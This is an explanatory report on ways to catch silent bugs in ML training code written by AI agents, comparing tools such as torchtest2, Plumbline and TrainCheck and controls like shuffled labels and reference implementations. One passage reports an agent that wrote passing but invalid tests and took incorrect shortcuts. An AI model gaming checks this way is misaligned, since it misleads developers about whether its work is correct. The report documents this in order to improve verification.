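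An unexpected starting loss doesn't always mean there is a bug. Gwardys (2026) found in *torchtest2* that bug-free versions of two image models start at two to six times the expected loss because their initial weights make them overconfident.

When a pretrained model is trained further, its starting loss should match the loss it had before. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system Amazon uses to validate the training of large language models. In one case, the loading code had transposed some of an OpenAI model's weight matrices. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the system's checks for stable training.

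Plumbline also creates known values to check against. It fills every weight with "not a number" before loading a model, so any weight the loader skips stays visibly invalid. To test whether a trained model is exported correctly, it trains for one step at a learning rate of zero. The exported weights must then equal the originals exactly.

Another common check is to train on the same few examples over and over. A large enough network should memorise them, and the loss should approach zero. If it doesn't, the learning rate may be zero or the loss may be disconnected from the weights. But a network can also memorise wrong labels, so the check passes even if the code has shuffled the inputs and labels separately.

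Gwardys measured how many bugs such tests catch using torchtest2, which runs up to 18 checks on a model and one batch of data. After freezing the tool, Gwardys injected 17 kinds of silent bug, one at a time, into 191 models from families not used in its development. A detection counted only if the tool failed the faulty model and passed the sound one.

| Test | Injected bugs caught |
|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% |
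| Watching 100 training steps for symptoms such as vanishing gradients | 48% |
| An older library, torchtest | 40% |
| Fitting one batch | 22% |
| Running one step and getting a finite loss | 0% |

The last row is close to what an agent relies on when it treats a clean exit as success. Fitting one batch is good at finding a few kinds of bug. On another set of 103 models, it caught 89% of zero learning rates but none of the unused layers. The check passed any model whose loss fell by 10%, so a stricter version might catch more.

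torchtest2 also failed 11 of the 191 sound models, or 6%, although most of those findings were accurate descriptions of the model. A full set of checks took a median of one second.

The 78% applies to bugs that Gwardys chose and injected, all of which affect the model or its training step, so it doesn't measure the share of an agent's silent bugs that the tool would catch. Among 28 reproduced bug reports from the programming forum Stack Overflow, nine were silent bugs. Only three of those were in parts of the program that the tool can check, and it flagged all three. The other six were elsewhere, for example in code that measured accuracy.

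### Controls with a known answer

Shuffling the labels at random removes any real relation between inputs and labels, so a model trained on them should do no better than chance on a test set with shuffled labels. With ten equally common classes and 1,000 test examples, chance is 10% with a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a score of 13% would be suspicious. If 70% of the examples belong to one class, a model can score 70% by always guessing that class.

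An agent can check for leaks by shuffling the labels and retraining the model, which takes one extra training run. A score above chance suggests a leak, but the check can miss one if the agent shuffles at the wrong point. Suppose the code duplicates examples of rare classes before it splits the data, so copies end up in both the training and test sets. If the agent shuffles the labels before the duplication, the copies share a label, and the model memorises it and scores above chance. If the agent shuffles afterwards, the copies get different labels and the leak stays hidden.

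Code that can't learn anything also passes this test, because its accuracy is at chance whatever the labels. The agent therefore also needs a positive control, and what it tests depends on where the agent introduces the effect. If the agent changes 50 wrong answers to right ones among the treated arm's 1,000 saved predictions, the reported difference should rise by exactly 5 percentage points. This tests the metric but not the training. To test the whole pipeline, the agent can make a change that is certain to matter, such as replacing every training image with noise. For a dangerous-capability test, a script that carries out a known solution should get full marks.

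A more elaborate control exposed a bug in one of the eight projects described by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, OpenAI's 2026 field report. Agents had rewritten bayesm, a statistics package, and added new samplers, which draw plausible parameter values given some data. The team used simulation-based calibration, which works as follows:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value at random from the model's prior, its assumptions before seeing any data.
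2. Simulate data from that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Record where the true value ranks among the samples.

Over many repetitions, a correct sampler makes every rank equally likely. Here the ranks for one parameter were skewed, which revealed a fault in how one sampler built its path through the possible values. The team had missed it earlier when they compared averages with those from an existing sampler.

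A second bug in the new samplers shows why a control needs varied cases. A function returned one divided by a variance instead of the variance. Models whose parameters all had similar spreads still passed the comparison of averages, because another part of the sampler compensated. The bug showed up only in a model where one parameter's spread was about nine times the others'.

Checks also need positive controls. When a check's tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline plants that fault in a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it catches the planted fault.

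### Seeds

Comparing weights after a few training steps tests whether the random seed works and takes very little compute. If two runs with different seeds produce the same weights, the code ignores or resets the seed. If two runs with the same seed produce different weights, the seed doesn't control some source of randomness.

The second test is harder on GPUs. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which identical training runs with fixed seeds differed by up to 2.9 points in accuracy. An agent can turn on the framework's deterministic settings, or run the unchanged program several times and treat a difference as meaningful only if it is larger than the variation between those runs.

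*EvoCast* replaces its current best forecasting model only if a new model's gain holds across several seeds. The agent can edit only the model's code, while fixed programs control the data, metric and evaluation. This stops the agent from introducing a bug into the metric, but a bug already in the fixed programs would affect every result.

### Comparing with a reference

In the field report's eight projects, agents did best when they could check their work against an external reference. In one project, Claude Code and Codex changed nearly 10,000 lines of code to move MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments immune cells may recognize, from one neural-network library to another. The old version's predictions for 315 input combinations served as the reference, and the comparison exposed small differences in default settings, such as how each library treats the edges of its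 input.

Another team used Claude Code to rewrite STAR, a program that matches genetic sequences to positions in a genome. Agreement with the original stalled at about 90% because several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the overall result worse. The team then let the agent add debugging output to both programs and follow single sequences through them. One bug was a `>=` where the original had `>`. Agreement eventually exceeded 99.8% on 10,000 yeast sequences.

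Even then, the comparison had covered only some of the output. When the team ran the new program in a standard analysis pipeline, they found that the program was adding 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average.

The checks themselves can be wrong. In a project to plant known mutations in sequencing data, a faulty audit showed an imbalance that didn't exist, and the agent changed the main program in response. In a data-compression project, the agent wrote tests that passed but were invalid. The developer caught the agent's incorrect shortcuts by reading the code at every iteration.

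Matching the original outputs can also take much longer than writing the code. In a project to combine 15 quality-control tools, the first version took days and the matching took another month. Li and colleagues collected these accounts from the developers afterward, so the report gives useful cases but no detection rate.

Wen and colleagues report that Plumbline found 61 problems across five language models and three training frameworks, 32 of them silent. Checks that compared part of the training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training. In one of those runs, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. The 29 out of 32 is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many problems Plumbline missed.

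Comparing training steps requires a tolerance, because sound programs also differ through rounding. For gradients g and reference gradients g*, Plumbline calculates

s = ‖g − g*‖ / ‖g*‖

and reports a failure if s is more than four times the measured noise. In the tests that Wen and colleagues examined, sound code reached up to 3.44 times the noise and faulty code started at 4.35, so the limit has little room on either side. *TTrace* (2025), which also compares training against a reference, derives its tolerance from a mathematical bound on rounding error. It found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a training framework.

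A new method often has no reference to compare against because nobody has run it before. Plumbline gives no verdict on the layers of one recent model for this reason. The agent can still test the parts that aren't new. If a new loss is the old loss plus w times an extra term, setting w to zero must reproduce the old result. This confirms that the agent hasn't broken the existing code, but it doesn't test the extra term. To test that term, the agent could calculate it by hand for two or three small examples and compare the results with the code's output.

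### A second implementation

A team can also create its own reference by having a second agent write the program from the specification and the data, without seeing the first agent's code or results. If the two programs produce different results, at least one of them is wrong or the specification is ambiguous. The specification has to be precise, like the contracts that ABE-Ralph gives its agents.

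Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, compared independent implementations, though not with agents kept apart in this way. They fine-tuned a small language model on medical questions in both PyTorch and their own framework, then wrote further versions in several programming languages. The comparison exposed 17 faults that work on a single implementation had missed. Five of these caused outright failures.

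The most damaging fault was in the training text, which in one version used a generic chat layout instead of the one the model had originally learned. Correcting this changed the loss on held-out text by 0.15, about 500 times as much as correcting two arithmetic faults. In another case, the program evaluated the model without its trained adapter, so the held-out loss stayed at its untrained value.

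Tran and Dang also list a precision setting that the program read and then ignored. None of the comparisons in their table exposed it, perhaps because all the versions used the same precision anyway. They reconstructed the table from development records and did not reinsert each fault to see which checks would catch it.

The second training run took about as much compute as the first, not counting the work of writing the program. Comparisons that need much less compute should come first. The untrained model should have the same loss in both programs, and here the two main versions agreed to six decimal places. Both programs should also turn the same few records into identical tokens. Checking this would have revealed the wrong chat layout.

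Comparing independently written programs can miss mistakes that the programs share. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs made correlated mistakes. Two agents running on the same model may also share a misreading, in which case their programs will agree on the wrong answer.

### Rules for every training step

Some bugs appear only after training has started. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which learns rules from programs known to work and checks throughout a new run that they hold. To learn the rules, it records calls to the training library and changes to the model, looks for patterns that always hold, and works out when each one applies. One rule is that an optimizer step must change the model's weights.

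A bug in the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, motivated TrainCheck. Several GPUs held copies of certain weights, which should have stayed identical. The bug limited the size of updates on only one GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days. In a reproduction, TrainCheck found the mismatch one training step after the bug first took effect.

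Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors to compare TrainCheck with other monitors.

| Monitor | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 of 20 |
| Loss, accuracy and similar signals | 2 of 20 |
| Rules about array shapes | 1 of 20 |

TrainCheck detected 18 errors, each within one training step of the fault taking effect, and missed two. In one of the detected errors, data-loading processes shared a seed and therefore fetched identical data. Changing the seed would probably not have revealed that bug, since the data could change while every process still fetched the same examples. The missed errors were a wrong count of training steps, which ended a run early, and a fault in saving a model. Both depended on ordinary program variables that TrainCheck doesn't track.

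False positive rates were below 2% when TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six programs. A developer may still have many reported violations to read. In one debugging case, TrainCheck reported 100, of which 52 were genuine. Monitoring usually added less than 2% to training time, though it slowed one very small program by a factor of 1.6. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours, but a team needs to do that only once for each set of programs.

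TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 errors, but it may not do as well on agents' experiments. Many of the 20 errors were in widely used libraries, and TrainCheck can learn how those libraries normally behave from other programs. A new loss function has no earlier runs to learn from. TrainCheck also reduces arrays of numbers to short fingerprints, so it can check whether two arrays are equal but not whether their values make sense.

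### Tracing a claim to its log

ScientistOne, the system built by Meng and colleagues, checks its papers before releasing them. As it drafts a paper, it tags each factual claim with a pointer to a specific source, such as a line in a log. A program confirms that the sources exist and that the main score matches the best run. The Claim Verifier then compares the numbers in the finished text with the evaluation logs, the method statements with the experiment logs, and the citations with the bibliography. The system rewrites or removes claims that fail.

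Checking claims against the log, as the Claim Verifier does, catches copying errors, invented results and numbers from the wrong run. It doesn't test the code that wrote the log, so if a faulty metric prints 0.91, a claim of 0.91 passes. A false claim about the method can also pass, because a log can record a setting that the code never used. Meng and colleagues don't report a separate detection rate for the Claim Verifier.

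### Measured rates and established practice

| Check | Evidence | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% of injected bugs | About a second |
| Fitting one batch | 22% of the same bugs | Seconds |
| TrainCheck | 18 of 20 real errors | Under 2% extra training time, after learning the rules |
| Comparison with a reference | First to find 29 of 32 silent problems | From one batch to a month of work |
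| Second implementation | 17 faults found | Writing the program and a second run |
| Shuffled labels, planted effects, new seeds, claim tracing | Practice and individual cases | From a few steps to a full run |

Only the first three rows contain detection rates, because only those tests used a known number of bugs. These rates are not comparable with one another, since the errors used to test TrainCheck came from real projects, while Gwardys injected the others.

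### One script with three bugs

In the script below, an agent tests whether augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, helps a ten-class classifier.

```python
# invented
def run(augment, seed):
    set_seed(42)                            # wrong: ignores the seed passed in
    model = Sequential(Backbone(), Linear(512, 10), Softmax(dim=1))
    opt = Adam(model.parameters())
    for x, y in train_batches():            # wrong: never uses "augment"
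        loss = cross_entropy(model(x), y)   # wrong: applies softmax again
        opt.zero_grad()
        loss.backward()
        opt.step()
    return accuracy(model, test_set)

for augment in [False, True]:
    scores = [run(augment, seed) for seed in range(5)]
    print(augment, mean(scores), stdev(scores))
```

Suppose the log shows 81.3 ± 0.1 without augmentation and 81.4 ± 0.1 with it, where the small differences come from GPU rounding. A standard calculation would then appear to rule out a gain of more than about 0.25 points. This is a false null result, caused by the unread flag, and it looks very precise because the runs repeated the same seed.

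| Check | Doubled softmax | Repeated seed | Unread flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loss near 2.30 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| One batch, loss falls by 10% | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| One batch, loss near zero | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Shuffled labels | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| New seed must change the weights | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| "Augment" must change the images | Missed | Missed | Caught |
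| Positive control: "augment" turns images into noise | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Independent second implementation | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| Tracing numbers to the log | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The first loss is about 2.30 with or without the extra softmax, because applying softmax again leaves equal probabilities equal. The loss can then drop to the 1.46 floor calculated earlier, which easily passes a rule requiring a 10% drop, so only the stricter one-batch test exposes the bug. Gwardys likewise found that a real case of this mistake passed the 10% rule but triggered a warning from torchtest2.

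The sixth row is a manipulation check, which takes only one batch. The positive control takes a full training run but tests more of the pipeline. If accuracy stays at 81% when "augment" is supposed to replace every image with noise, the setting isn't reaching the data.

TrainCheck would probably miss all three bugs. Each run looks like ordinary training on its own, and the repeated seed shows only when someone compares runs.

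The agent also has to keep checking after it finds the first bug. If it runs only the strict one-batch test, it will remove the extra softmax, probably get a better score, and then report the same false null result with more confidence.
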